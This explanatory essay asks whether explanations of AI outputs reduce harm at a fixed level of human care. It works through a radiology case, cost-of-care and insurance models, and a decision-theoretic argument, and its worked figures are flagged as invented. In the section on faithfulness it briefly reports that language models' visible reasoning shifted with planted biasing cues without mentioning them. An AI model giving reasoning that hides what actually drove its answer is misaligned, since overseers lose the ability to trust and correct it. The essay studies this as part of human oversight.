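# Does explainability reduce harm from AI systems, and how much explanation does a deployer need?

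## Explanations, deployers, supervisors and care

An explanation of an AI system is information for a person about why the system produced an output or how it generally behaves. Explainability is the degree to which a system can be explained in a way its intended audience understands. Many laws and safety proposals are based on the assumption that a person who can see why a system gave an output will catch more of its mistakes, and that this will reduce harm with the same supervisory effort. This is an empirical assumption that could hold for some explanations, people and tasks and fail for others.

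*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) works through the case of a hospital that uses an AI tool to look for bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. The tool moves suspicious scans up the radiologist's worklist, marks the suspect region with a box or a coloured overlay, and attaches a probability. The radiologist reads the same scan, writes the report, and may ignore or overrule the tool. If the tool misses a bleed and the radiologist accepts its result, the patient may reach a neurosurgeon too late, while an accepted false alarm can lead to unnecessary treatment. Such tools do worse on scans of patients who moved, scans taken after surgery, scans showing harmless calcium deposits, and scans from scanners or patient groups that differ from those in their training data.

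The radiologist needs different information to catch different kinds of mistake. If the tool has put a box around a bright spot and labelled it a bleed, the box is nearly all the radiologist needs, since one look may be enough to recognise the spot as calcium. If the tool has found nothing in a patient who had brain surgery last week, there is no spot to check. A picture of the regions that weighed most in the tool's answer would not help much, because the worry is that the tool missed something. A general warning that the tool often misses bleeds after surgery is more useful, because a radiologist who knows this will go back and read the scan slice by slice.

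### Who needs to understand what

The developer is the organisation that builds the AI system. The deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own work, here the hospital. The supervisor is the person who reviews the system's outputs and can override them, here the radiologist.

A deployer's expertise has at least two levels. In a hospital, the organisation chooses the product, configures it, decides which patients it may be used on and sets how much time a radiologist gets per scan. The supervisor decides about one scan at a time. A hospital can be good at either job and bad at the other.

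The framework of Gaube and colleagues, which grew out of a 2025 research seminar, gives this split a structure. They define human oversight as a deliberate activity, one that somebody has to assign, and they judge its effectiveness by whether harms become less likely and less severe. A task layer holds the AI system, its users and the work itself. Around it sits an oversight layer, which they divide further:

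- Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do damage, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report.
- Systemic oversight looks at many cases over weeks or months. A safety team might notice that the tool has begun to miss more bleeds on one scanner, and retrain it or suspend its use.
- Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts.

In each of these roles, people monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene. One person may hold several roles, and the radiologist who uses the tool is usually also its real-time overseer. But people in different roles have quite different information. A radiologist cannot tell from one shift that a miss rate has doubled, whereas the safety team can see it in the logs, but too late to help the patients already recorded there.

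Expertise also comes in three kinds. Domain expertise is knowledge of the task, such as reading scans. Technical expertise is knowledge of how AI systems work and fail. System familiarity is experience with one particular system and its usual mistakes. Radiologists have plenty of domain expertise but often little technical expertise. In *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis*, Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues (2026) surveyed 26 radiologists and 20 trainees and found that 52% had no significant experience with machine learning. System familiarity is the easiest of the three to lose. A hospital may send its night-time scans to an outside reading service, and as Gaube and colleagues point out, that service may use a different AI system, which makes different mistakes.

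### Kinds of explanation

The most common kind of explanation is feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. For an image, the scores are shown as a saliency map, or heatmap, which is a coloured overlay that is brightest over the region that contributed most to the tool's "bleed" label. For text, they are shown by highlighting words. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives a fact-checking example in which "Rodney", "California" and "USA" might have the highest scores. Some methods compute these scores by deleting or masking part of the input and measuring how much the output changes. Others calculate how sensitive the output is to a small change in each part.

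A system can also show the radiologist earlier scans, with confirmed diagnoses, that it treats as most similar to the present one. Many radiologists already work in a similar way. In the survey by Ketabi and colleagues, 33 of the 46 said similar cases help them decide at least sometimes.

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For instance, the tool would not have flagged the scan if the bright area had been slightly smaller.

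Written reasons are sentences that accompany an output, such as "bright crescent along the left side of the skull, typical of a bleed over the brain's surface". They are easy to read because they don't have to follow the input's wording or layout.

Language models offer a further kind of explanation called visible reasoning, or "chain of thought", which is the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer. A model checking a scan report against a discharge letter, for example, might list and compare the findings in each before stating that the two disagree. Visible reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how models reach their answers. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

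The remaining kind of explanation is a reading of the model's internal activity. Between input and output, a language model works on long lists of numbers called activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method for translating activations into English. When applied to a model partway through a couplet, the method produced text about ending the next line on "rabbit" before the model had written that line. Such readings take substantial resources to produce, and for now they are more useful to developers and auditors than to radiology staff.

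In the survey by Ketabi and colleagues, 79% of the senior radiologists and 65% of the trainees chose heatmaps when asked what makes a model explainable to them. Only a third of respondents chose counterfactuals. The two groups differed most on standard clinical scoring systems, such as the scale radiologists use to grade breast images. 86% of the seniors wanted explanations in those terms, and none of the trainees did. These preferences are not evidence that a heatmap helps anyone catch an error.

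All these examples explain a single output. An explanation can also cover general behaviour, for example that the tool relies heavily on brightness and so confuses calcium with fresh blood. Performance figures ("the tool misses one bleed in twenty") and confidence scores ("87% likely to be a bleed") are not explanations, because they give no reasons, but they may be more useful to a supervisor than reasons would be. (Both numbers are invented.) The radiologists in the survey ranked a model's performance first when judging its outputs, its confidence second and the quality of its explanations third. Most also said that a model as good as a radiologist could enter their workflow without being explainable, although 42 of the 46 had called explainability a precondition of trust. These answers are hard to reconcile, and the respondents probably used "explainability" to mean several different things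 they wanted.

### Convincing and faithful

Sun distinguishes three qualities of an explanation. It is plausible if people find it coherent and understandable, and faithful if it reflects what the model computed. It has utility if it helps the user reach a goal, such as a more accurate decision. None of these guarantees the others, and the gap between plausibility and faithfulness causes the most trouble. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) notes that a plausible explanation can seem logical to its audience whether or not it is correct.

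This is because readers cannot see the computation and can only compare the explanation with what they would have said themselves. A written reason that mentions a crescent along the skull convinces a radiologist because a radiologist would have mentioned it too, but the tool may have reacted to a scanner label in the corner of the image. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) summarises a documented case in language models. Turpin and colleagues planted biasing cues in questions and found that the models' visible reasoning shifted with the cues but never mentioned them.

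Explanations drawn from a model's internal activity can also be wrong. Anthropic's method trains one network to turn activations into text and a second to rebuild the activations from that text, and it rewards text that allows a close reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) state in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that this training does not explicitly reward faithful explanations. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can carry enough information to identify an internal state and still be wrong about what that state does, much as a file number identifies a patient's record without giving a diagnosis. Anthropic warns that the explanations sometimes invent details, and its researchers look for recurring themes in them and seek independent confirmation.

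The better test is to change the thing that the explanation names and see whether the output changes as it should. Šekrst and Geld take as their benchmark an experiment in which researchers asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An internal feature associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and put one for California in its place, the model answered "Sacramento". This check could have exposed a wrong explanation. The rhyme example has passed a weaker test of this kind. Researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, rebuilt the activations from it and steered the model by the difference. The line then ended on "mouse" about half the time. For a heatmap, Ketabi and colleagues suggest altering the highlighted region and measuring the effect on the model's performance. Experiments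 like the Dallas one take a great deal of human effort for each question, so few of the explanations that reach a supervisor will have been tested this way.

A faithful explanation describes the model, which may itself be wrong about the world. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) describes two models that predict a phenomenon equally well, only one of which shares the phenomenon's real structure. Faithful explanations of both models pass the same tests, but a scientist who reads them as accounts of nature will be right only about the model that shares that structure. For the radiologist, a faithful heatmap is most valuable when it reveals a bad reason, such as the label in the corner.

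An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. If a tool points to a bright crescent on a scan, the radiologist can check whether it is there, even if the tool didn't use it to reach its output. An explanation is verifiable if it lets the reader check the output with less effort than solving the case afresh. Verifiability matters most for judging the current output, while faithfulness matters more for predicting where the tool will go wrong next, which the safety team needs to do at least as much as the radiologist.

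### Care, harm and reliance

Care is the effort people put into preventing harm, here mainly the supervisor's time and attention per case. Expected harm is the probability of each harmful outcome times its severity, summed over all cases. Reading an explanation also takes care, so a fair comparison has to count both the time a radiologist spends on the heatmap and the time it saves.

Suppose the tool gives a yes-or-no answer on 1,000 scans and is wrong on 50. The radiologist overrides 30 of the 50 wrong answers, a catch rate of 60%, and 19 of the 950 right ones, a false override rate of 2%. Accepting the other 20 wrong answers is over-reliance, and overriding the 19 right ones is under-reliance. Together, the radiologist and the tool get 961 scans right, against 950 for the tool alone. If the radiologist alone would have got 940 right, the pair shows complementary performance, which means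 a person and an AI do better together than either does alone. Gaube and colleagues call this synergy and treat it as the most demanding standard for oversight, above detecting errors and taking over when the system fails.

Greater accuracy does not always mean less harm, though. Suppose the 30 catches were all false alarms, and in all 19 mistaken overrides the radiologist dismissed a real bleed that the tool had found. The pair would be more accurate than the tool alone but quite possibly worse for the patients.

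An explanation that makes the radiologist more suspicious of all the tool's outputs will raise both the catch rate and the false override rate, and one that is always persuasive will lower both. To improve one rate without worsening the other, an explanation has to look different to the supervisor when the tool is wrong than when it is right.

### What explanation cannot supply

Suppose the explanation does its job and the radiologist sees that the tool is wrong. Whether the patient benefits depends on other things. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose four conditions that a person must meet to oversee a system effectively:

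- Causal power: the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A radiologist whose corrections never reach the treating doctor lacks it.
- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including the risk and what would reduce it.
- Self-control: the person can decide on a course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion undermines this, and so does a job so dull that anyone's mind would wander.
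- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk, and no conflicting interest gets in the way.

Sterz and colleagues map practical measures onto these conditions. They place explainable AI under the understandability of the system, which they link only to epistemic access. In their account, domain expertise supports both epistemic access and causal power, training the supervisor can support all four conditions, and time pressure can damage the first two. Explanations may also have side effects on the other conditions, for instance if a radiologist who sees reasons stays more alert, but this would need to be shown. The distinction between epistemic access and the other conditions matters for any rule that requires effective human oversight, as the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems.

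Even epistemic access requires more than an explanation. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as detecting a signal among noise, which can fail in three ways: the relevant cue may be missing, the supervisor may not notice it, or the supervisor may notice it but misread it. A heatmap supplies the cue, but a radiologist with a long worklist may never look at it, and one who does may take highlighting over the right part of the brain as proof that the tool has read the scan correctly.

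## The argument that explanation lowers expected harm at a fixed level of care

We can use the economics of accidents to state what an explanation is supposed to achieve. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, begins with accidents that only one side can do much to prevent, such as a burst water main that floods a basement. The injurer spends x on care. An accident happens with probability p(x), which falls as x rises, and causes harm h. The social goal is to minimize x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm.

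In Shavell's example, an accident costs 100. Without care it happens with probability 15%, so the expected harm is 15. Moderate care costs 3 and lowers the probability to 10%, for a total of 13. High care costs 6 and lowers it to 8%, for a total of 14. Moderate care is best, even though high care would prevent more accidents, because high care costs 3 more and reduces expected harm by only 2.

A patient whose bleed goes undetected is in much the same position as the owner of the basement, since only the hospital's care affects the risk. The hospital can lower the risk by raising its level of care, for example by giving the radiologist more time per scan. An explanation is supposed to lower the probability of an accident at the level of care the hospital already provides. If a good explanation lowered the probability under moderate care from 10% to 8% (an invented figure), the total would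 fall from 13 to 11, and the explanation would be worth up to 2.

American law has a similar test for whether somebody took enough care, which comes from Judge Learned Hand's 1947 opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* broke loose from its pier, drifted into a tanker whose propeller tore a hole in it, and sank. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but their crews did not know it was leaking because its attendant had left the day before. Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability P that the barge breaks away, the injury L that would follow, and the burden B of adequate precautions. An owner who does not take them is liable if B is less than P times L. Hand held that it was fair to require an attendant on board during daylight working hours.

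Feldman and Kim, in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, argue that Hand's own test differs somewhat from the one law-and-economics scholars now use. Either way, when a precaution removes only part of the risk, it makes sense to compare its cost with the harm it removes. Keeping an attendant aboard the barge increases the level of care, while an explanation is more like a better lamp for an attendant who is already there.

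### The premises

The argument for explanation can then run as follows.

1. An AI system gives some wrong outputs, and a wrong output causes harm if nobody overrides it.
2. A supervisor who spends a given amount of care per case overrides only some of the wrong outputs.
3. A suitable explanation gives the supervisor evidence, beyond the output itself, about whether the output is wrong.
4. With that evidence and the same total care, the supervisor overrides more of the wrong outputs, and any additional overrides of right outputs cost less than the additional catches save.
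5. Supplying the explanation does not make the system so much less accurate that the gain disappears.
6. So expected harm falls while care stays the same.

Hardly anyone disputes the first two premises. The third is true only of explanations that look different to the supervisor when the output is wrong.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which is a stronger claim than it looks. Reading the explanation uses up some of the fixed amount of care, so the explanation has to make up for the time it takes away from examining the case. The premise also compares two kinds of mistake, which may cause very different amounts of harm. Critics of explainability requirements attack the fifth premise.

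### When an explanation lowers harm

Take N cases, and let the AI be wrong in a share q of them. There are then qN wrong outputs and (1 − q)N right ones. The supervisor's catch rate is d, so a share 1 − d of the wrong outputs slips through, and each of these costs M. The supervisor also overrides a share f of the right outputs, and each of those mistakes costs K. Expected harm is the sum of the two:

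H = N[q(1 − d)M + (1 − q)fK]

This is a simplification because it assumes that overriding a wrong output always fully corrects the error, although a radiologist may reject a false "bleed" and then record another wrong diagnosis. It also assumes that all missed errors are equally harmful.

Now let an explanation change the catch rate by Δd and the false override rate by Δf, with everything else as before. Harm falls only if

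qMΔd > (1 − q)KΔf

The left side is the harm per case that the additional catches prevent, and the right side is the harm per case that the additional false overrides cause. The right side can easily be larger because most outputs of a decent system are correct. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, and a missed error and a false override do equal harm, there are 19 correct outputs for every wrong one. A rise of one percentage point in the false override rate then cancels a rise of 19 points in the catch rate.

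The following table gives an example with 10,000 cases, an AI error rate of 5% and K = 1. All the numbers are invented.

| | Catch rate | False override rate | Missed errors | False overrides | H if M = 1 | H if M = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40% | 2% | 300 | 190 | 490 | 1,690 |
| Informative explanation | 55% | 2% | 225 | 190 | 415 | 1,315 |
| Merely persuasive explanation | 30% | 1% | 350 | 95 | 445 | 1,845 |

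With M = 1, the AI alone would cause a harm of 500, so a supervisor without explanations reduces harm by only 10. The informative explanation prevents 75 further errors. On Hand's reasoning, it is worth buying if it costs less than 75 units over the 10,000 cases, or $7.50 per case if one unit of harm is $1,000. The false override rate could also rise from 2% to almost 2.8% as a side effect before the whole gain was lost.

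The merely persuasive explanation makes the supervisor more inclined to agree with the AI whether it is right or wrong, which lowers the catch rate. With M = 1, it still reduces harm from 490 to 445, because the supervisor wrongly overrides 95 fewer correct outputs and misses only 50 more errors. Anyone who measured only overall accuracy would wrongly conclude that the explanation had helped people spot mistakes. With M = 5, the same explanation raises harm from 1,690 to 1,845. It raises harm whenever a missed error does more than 1.9 times as much harm as a false override, and the ratio is probably much higher than that for a missed bleed in the skull.

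The gain also shrinks as the AI becomes more accurate, because there are fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to override by mistake. If the error rate were 1% instead of 5%, the informative explanation would prevent 15 errors in 10,000 cases instead of 75, and a rise of about 0.15 percentage points in the false override rate would cancel the benefit (with M = 1).

### How much explanation to buy

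The example compares having an explanation with having none. A deployer or developer can also choose how much to invest in making a system understandable. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki (2021), in *Algorithmic Insurance*, treat this choice as part of a model of insurance against the damage that AI errors cause. They measure risk by the average loss in the worst few per cent of scenarios, and not by the average loss over all of them, because an insurer has to survive the rare ruinous year. If R is this tail risk for the AI system without any help from interpretability, the risk that remains is

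R × (1 − ξg(ζ))

Here ζ (zeta) is the level of interpretability, from 0 for a black box to 1 for full transparency. The function g converts that level into a benefit, which rises from 0 to 1. The number ξ (xi), also between 0 and 1, caps the share of the risk that people can remove. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki define it as the system's tail risk divided by that of a human doing the same task. This definition is generous, because if ξ is 0.5, a person working alone would have twice the system's tail risk but could remove half of the system's risk at full transparency. People who do worse than a system overall can catch many of its errors if they make mistakes on different cases, but ξ does not depend on whether they do.

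The insurance premium shrinks by the same factor as the risk. If the premium for the black box is A, interpretability saves Aξg(ζ). It also costs c(ζ), which rises more and more steeply as the system approaches full transparency. The best level is the one at which the next small step costs exactly as much as it saves, or c′(ζ) = Aξg′(ζ). When g(ζ) = ζ^b and c(ζ) = c₀ζ^a, with a greater than b, the solution is

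ζ* = (Aξb / c₀a)^(1/(a − b))

with a maximum of 1.

The answer depends heavily on the shape of g, and Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki allow three shapes. The benefit may grow in proportion to interpretability, grow quickly and then level off because people can absorb only a limited amount, or stay small until the supervisor reaches a critical level of understanding. An invented case with a premium of $100,000, ξ = 0.5 and a cost of $50,000 × ζ² illustrates the difference.

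| Shape of g | Best level ζ* | Premium saved | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off: g = √ζ | 0.40 | $31,500 | $7,900 | $23,600 |
| Proportional: g = ζ | 0.50 | $25,000 | $12,500 | $12,500 |
| Slow start: g = ζ^1.5 | 0.56 | $21,100 | $15,800 | $5,300 |

Full transparency would save $50,000 and cost $50,000 under all three shapes, so the firm would gain nothing from it. When the benefit starts slowly, the firm has to buy more interpretability than in the other cases and gets less for it.

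Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki also apply the model to AI-assisted mammography, where ζ instead means the share of examinations that a radiologist reviews alongside the system, and the cost is the radiologist's fee. With ξ = 0.5, a benefit that starts slowly (ζ^1.5) and a cost that rises with the cube of ζ, the best share is 33% in screening, for a net gain of about $63,300 a year, and 46% in diagnostic work, for about $27,200. These results count only the savings on the premium. If the firm also counts the losses it bears itself and the capital it has to hold against them, the best policy is for a radiologist to review every examination. But reviewing a larger share of examinations is an increase in care, so the case study doesn't show what an explanation does at a fixed level of care.

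The general model cannot settle that question either. In the harm formula, setting f to zero and d to ξg(ζ) gives

H = NqM(1 − ξg(ζ))

which has the same form as the insurance model, with expected harm in place of tail risk. In this version nobody ever overrides a right output. Because g can only rise, no explanation can lower the catch rate, and the merely persuasive explanation from the first table cannot occur. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki state openly that they assume interpretability lets people catch errors, and they regard the assumption as consistent with studies in manufacturing and healthcare. Once somebody has measured g for a given task, their model is a good way to decide how much to spend. Whether g rises at all is what the dispute about explanation is about.

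### The accuracy objection

Critics of explainability requirements say a system should be judged by how often it is right. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) traces the medical version of this view to a 2019 article by London. Doctors often cannot explain why their treatments work, and they prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone understood its mechanism. London sees no reason to hold AI systems to a higher standard. If a hospital chooses a less accurate system because it is explainable, it will miss disease in some patients and put others through unnecessary tests.

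Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, support the view with an argument from the theory of knowledge. They imagine a black-box system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Medical staff are justified in believing its results without following the computation, they argue, if the process that produces them gives trustworthy results most of the time. The evidence for that can come from checking the system against known solutions and experimental data, testing how robust its results are, looking at its record of past use, and asking experts.

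They also doubt that explanations could do better. A heatmap or decision tree meant to explain a black box is itself the product of an algorithm, so the user needs a reason to trust that second algorithm too. This is a serious problem when the explanation must be faithful, but a smaller one when the user can verify it. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* defends approximate explanations on practical grounds, since they can improve the combined accuracy of clinicians and AI systems even if they do not reproduce the system's reasoning.

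Durán and Jongsma do not want doctors to follow a reliable system blindly. When a system predicts that a premature baby will develop sepsis, a dangerous infection, one doctor may give antibiotics at once and another may wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both can be reasonable. The doctors disagree about M and K in the harm formula, and the system's accuracy, however high, cannot determine what M and K should be.

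Buijsman recounts how Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, responds to the reasons for wanting interpretability. People who want it to justify their decisions already have a justification if the process is reliable. Those who want it to prevent discrimination can compare outcomes between groups and correct the system without understanding it. For those who want to reconcile their own judgement with the system's, knowing which features it considered should be enough. Buijsman thinks this last claim is unlikely, because in experiments, showing people how much each feature mattered led to little or no improvement in their decisions.

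Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, raises a different difficulty. An explanation helps people accept or overrule a decision only if they already know which considerations are acceptable. But if they could list those considerations, Robbins argues, they could write them into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning. This argument is too strong, because a radiologist can recognise a scanner label as a bad reason for diagnosing a bleed without being able to list all the good reasons. Robbins argues more convincingly that the need for an explanation depends on the decision and the harm it could do, not on the kind of system that made it. This fits the harm formula, in which the same rise in the catch rate prevents five times as much harm when a missed error does five times as much harm.

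The invented example from the first table lets us quantify the accuracy objection. The opaque system is wrong in 5% of cases and, with a supervisor, causes a harm of 490. With M = K = 1, an explainable system that is less accurate but comes with the informative explanation would cause a harm of 10,000 × [0.45q + 0.02(1 − q)], where q is its error rate. This reaches 490 when q is about 6.7%. Below that rate the explainable system is the better choice, even though it may make up to 174 more mistakes in 10,000 cases. At an error rate of 8% it causes a harm of 544, so the opaque system is better and London's conclusion holds.

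This threshold hardly changes with M and is still about 6.7% when M = 5. But it does depend on the explanation being informative. With the merely persuasive explanation, the threshold is 5.7% when M = 1 and 4.6% when M = 5, so in the latter case the explainable system would have to be more accurate than the opaque one.

It is also unclear how often explainability reduces accuracy. Buijsman cites four studies that looked for such a trade-off and found no clear one. A deployer that adds a heatmap to its existing system does not change that system's error rate. The objection is strongest when the deployer must choose between a simple model that people can follow and a complex one that works better.

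Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, respond to the charge that preferring interpretable systems is a "lethal prejudice". They point out that clinicians may prefer these systems to more accurate black boxes. A hospital does not benefit from an accurate system if its doctors refuse to use it.

### Buijsman's reply

Buijsman accepts, for the sake of argument, that only outcomes matter. He replies that a system's accuracy alone doesn't determine the outcome, because a person usually makes the final decision, and people reject good advice and accept bad advice. In one experiment he cites, participants who saw answers from a system that was right 86% of the time did no better than those who saw none.

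A small rise in false overrides can cancel a gain in accuracy. In the invented example, an opaque system that is wrong in 4% of cases could replace the one that is wrong in 5%, with the catch rate still at 40%. If supervisors are slightly more suspicious of the new system, so that the false override rate rises from 2% to just over 2.6%, the whole improvement is lost (with M = K = 1). The most accurate system on the market may therefore not lead to the fewest wrong decisions.

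This does not show that explanations are the remedy, and Buijsman admits that the usual kinds have done little to improve people's decisions in experiments. He points out that participants in these studies also got no better at predicting what the system would do. In his view, the explanations did not produce understanding, so the studies are little guide to what understanding would achieve. He puts more weight on a few experiments in which explanations made the AI's answers easier to check. He also argues that people would not bother to explain important decisions to one another if it did not help.

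This point has some merit, but it makes the claim easier to defend and less useful. If only explanations that produce understanding count, a defender of the claim can always blame a disappointing experiment on a bad explanation. A hospital has to choose among the explanations that developers actually supply, and the fourth premise is still just as uncertain for those.

His second reply is that explanations help people correct mistakes later. Someone who has received a wrong decision may agree with all the facts in the file and object only to the reasoning, so they need to know what it was. The people who maintain the system also need to know why it failed so they can prevent it from failing again. Buijsman's example is Tesla's driving software, which mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light. Anyone could guess the cause of that error from the moon's colour and shape, but the causes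 of most errors are harder to guess.

A 2015 study of pneumonia patients by Caruana and colleagues is a better example of an error that people would otherwise have missed. The more accurate model in that study rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. This was true in the data because hospitals sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the ratings to decide who could go home would have put them in danger. The researchers preferred a less accurate model that let them see the weight on asthma and change it. A defender of accuracy can answer that the first model correctly predicted what it was trained to predict, and that testing it on the hospital's actual decision would have exposed the problem. But somebody has to think of running that test, and a readable model may give them the idea.

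This kind of benefit lowers the error rate in the harm formula rather than raising the catch rate. If an explanation helped the safety team find one systematic fault and bring the error rate down from 5% to 4%, harm would fall from 490 to 432 even if supervisors caught no additional errors. That is most of the reduction the informative explanation achieves. However, finding the fault takes additional care from the safety team, so this is not strictly a gain at a fixed level of care. Buijsman is also cautious about how far such repairs can go. Developers have few ways to change a system's behaviour other than training it on more or different data, and changes to its internal workings can have side effects that are hard to foresee.

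Buijsman's practical advice is to avoid setups in which a person merely checks an AI's decision. He describes three alternatives:

- A sepsis tool suggests hypotheses and further tests instead of a diagnosis, so that doctors can explain their decision by the test results.
- In a Swedish breast-screening trial, one radiologist and one AI system read the images independently, and a flag from either led to further tests. Compared with the usual two radiologists, this saved work and found more cancers.
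- A health insurer lets an AI system approve the claims it scores highly. Employees judge all the others without seeing any AI advice.

None of these requires anyone to understand the AI. They also challenge the argument for explanation, because a deployer with a fixed amount of care could devote it to them instead, and independent reading may prevent more harm than explained outputs would.

Buijsman acknowledges that if an opaque system still leads to better results after accounting for the difficulties with reliance and correction, there is no outcome-based argument against using it. Other reasons for explanation do not depend on harm. People need to know the grounds of a decision to argue their own case and plan their lives, and some philosophers hold that power over citizens is legitimate only if those who wield it can explain its use.

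## Why the gain can vanish in theory

The fourth premise, that an explanation lets a supervisor override more wrong outputs with the same care, has a theoretical problem. For example, software produces a heatmap from the scan and the tool's answer, and the radiologist already has both, so it is not obvious how the radiologist could learn anything new from the heatmap.

### An ideal reasoner gains nothing

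In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) formalize this puzzle as a theorem. They describe a decision by the actions a person can take, the possible states of the world, the probability of each state, and the payoff for each combination of action and state. For a CT scan, the state is whether the patient has a bleed. A signal is anything the person sees before acting.

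They then imagine an ideal reasoner who knows how often every signal goes with every state, updates beliefs by the rules of probability, and always picks the action with the highest expected payoff. With a signal V, this reasoner's average payoff is

R(V) = E_v[ max_a E[u(a, s) | V = v] ]

where a is the action, s the state and u the payoff. For each value v of the signal, the reasoner works out the expected payoff of every action and takes the best one. R is the average of these best payoffs over all values of the signal. Nobody who sees only V can do better on average.

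Let X be the features of the case, Ŷ the AI's prediction and Z the explanation. Proposition 1 states that

R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

so the explanation adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who has the features and the prediction.

The proof relies on a theorem that Blackwell published in the early 1950s. If someone can produce one source of information from another without looking at the world again, the first is a "garbling" of the second, and no decision-maker can do better with the garbling than with the original. For example, a blurred photocopy of a scan is a garbling of the scan, because anyone who has the scan could blur it. The scan therefore supports every decision that the photocopy supports. An explanation is a function of the features and the prediction, so anyone who has those two could in principle work it out. Anyone who has all three can ignore the explanation, so the features and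 the prediction are worth the same with or without it.

This reasoning also makes the AI's prediction redundant. If X contains everything the AI saw, the AI's answer is also a function of X, so the ideal reasoner doesn't need it. Real radiologists are not ideal reasoners, so the theorem does not prove that explanations are useless. But it does imply that an explanation of this kind can only help people who don't use all the information in the case, and that it can never raise their performance above R(X).

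### Measuring the room for improvement

Guo and colleagues define three values that a deployer or researcher can estimate in turn. The theoretic value is how much higher the ideal reasoner's average payoff is when it knows the features of each case than when it knows only the base rates. Suppose an invasive test is worth 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and not testing is always worth 0.5. If 40% of patients have the disease (an invented figure), testing everyone averages 0.4, so someone who knows only the base rate should never test, and gets 0.5. If scans separated sick from healthy patients perfectly, the reasoner would test only the sick and average 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, so the theoretic value would be 0.2. This calculation doesn't involve the explanation. When the theoretic value is close to zero, no explanation of the case can do much good, because there is little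 to gain from telling cases apart.

The human-complementary value excludes information people already get from the case. Researchers record people's decisions without the explanation, give those decisions to the ideal reasoner as a signal, and compare the result with R(X). The ideal reasoner can correct for a habit such as testing too often, so the difference measures only the information missing from those decisions.

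The behavioural value is the effect on real people, measured by giving the explanation to some of them at random. It can be negative.

In the worked example, a physician must decide from a chest X-ray whether to biopsy a patient who may have a heart problem. Guo and colleagues took X-rays from a large hospital dataset, used blood tests to establish who was ill, and applied the payoffs above. The theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the payoff from base rates alone. They compared two feature attribution methods with two kinds of example, one showing the most similar case with the same prediction and the other showing the most similar case with a different prediction. The examples carried more information about the illness than the attributions did, but all four explanations carried far less than the X-rays, so a physician would still have to read the X-ray.

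The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, which means that the physicians' decisions had captured little of the useful information. Guo and colleagues simulated those decisions by applying rules to the findings in radiology reports, so the result is limited evidence about real physicians. Nobody made decisions with the explanations either, so the example doesn't measure behavioural value. It shows that there was room for an explanation to help, but not whether any of the four would have.

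A hospital could follow the same procedure before it buys anything. It would need old cases with known outcomes and a sample of its radiologists' decisions made without explanations. If those decisions already contain nearly all the useful information, better explanations of individual outputs are probably a poor investment.

### Supervisors who can still benefit

Real supervisors fall short of the ideal most often because they lack time. A radiologist with a long worklist gets only a rough impression of each scan, and an explanation may help them find the relevant part faster. Guo and colleagues also consider people who have the right information but choose badly because they cannot think the decision through. An explanation may help these people estimate whether the AI is right, for instance by letting them compare the features it used with the ones they would have used. That works only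 if the AI tends to be wrong more often when its reasons are strange.

A supervisor may also lack information that the AI had. Suppose the tool has the patient's full record and the radiologist has only the scan. An explanation that mentions a recent prescription for blood thinners then gives the radiologist a new fact, which would help even an ideal reasoner. The hospital could achieve much the same by showing the radiologist the prescription.

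Finally, the ideal reasoner knows how often the AI errs on each type of case, but a supervisor new to the system does not. The warning that a tool often misses bleeds after surgery supplies this kind of information. Guo and colleagues point out that such summaries of the AI's errors can be more useful than information about the case itself, if they lead people to make better use of what only those people know.

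They also consider the extreme case of a person who knows nothing about either the task or the system. Such a person has no basis for judging the prediction or the explanation, and can benefit only if the explanation directly conveys how likely the answer is to be right. By this argument, the least expert supervisors need a reliable probability more than they need reasons, because they cannot tell good reasons from bad ones.

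### Discernment and suspicion

An explanation can change a supervisor's decisions without improving them. Signal detection theory, which psychologists have used since the 1960s to study how people pick out faint signals, separates the two effects.

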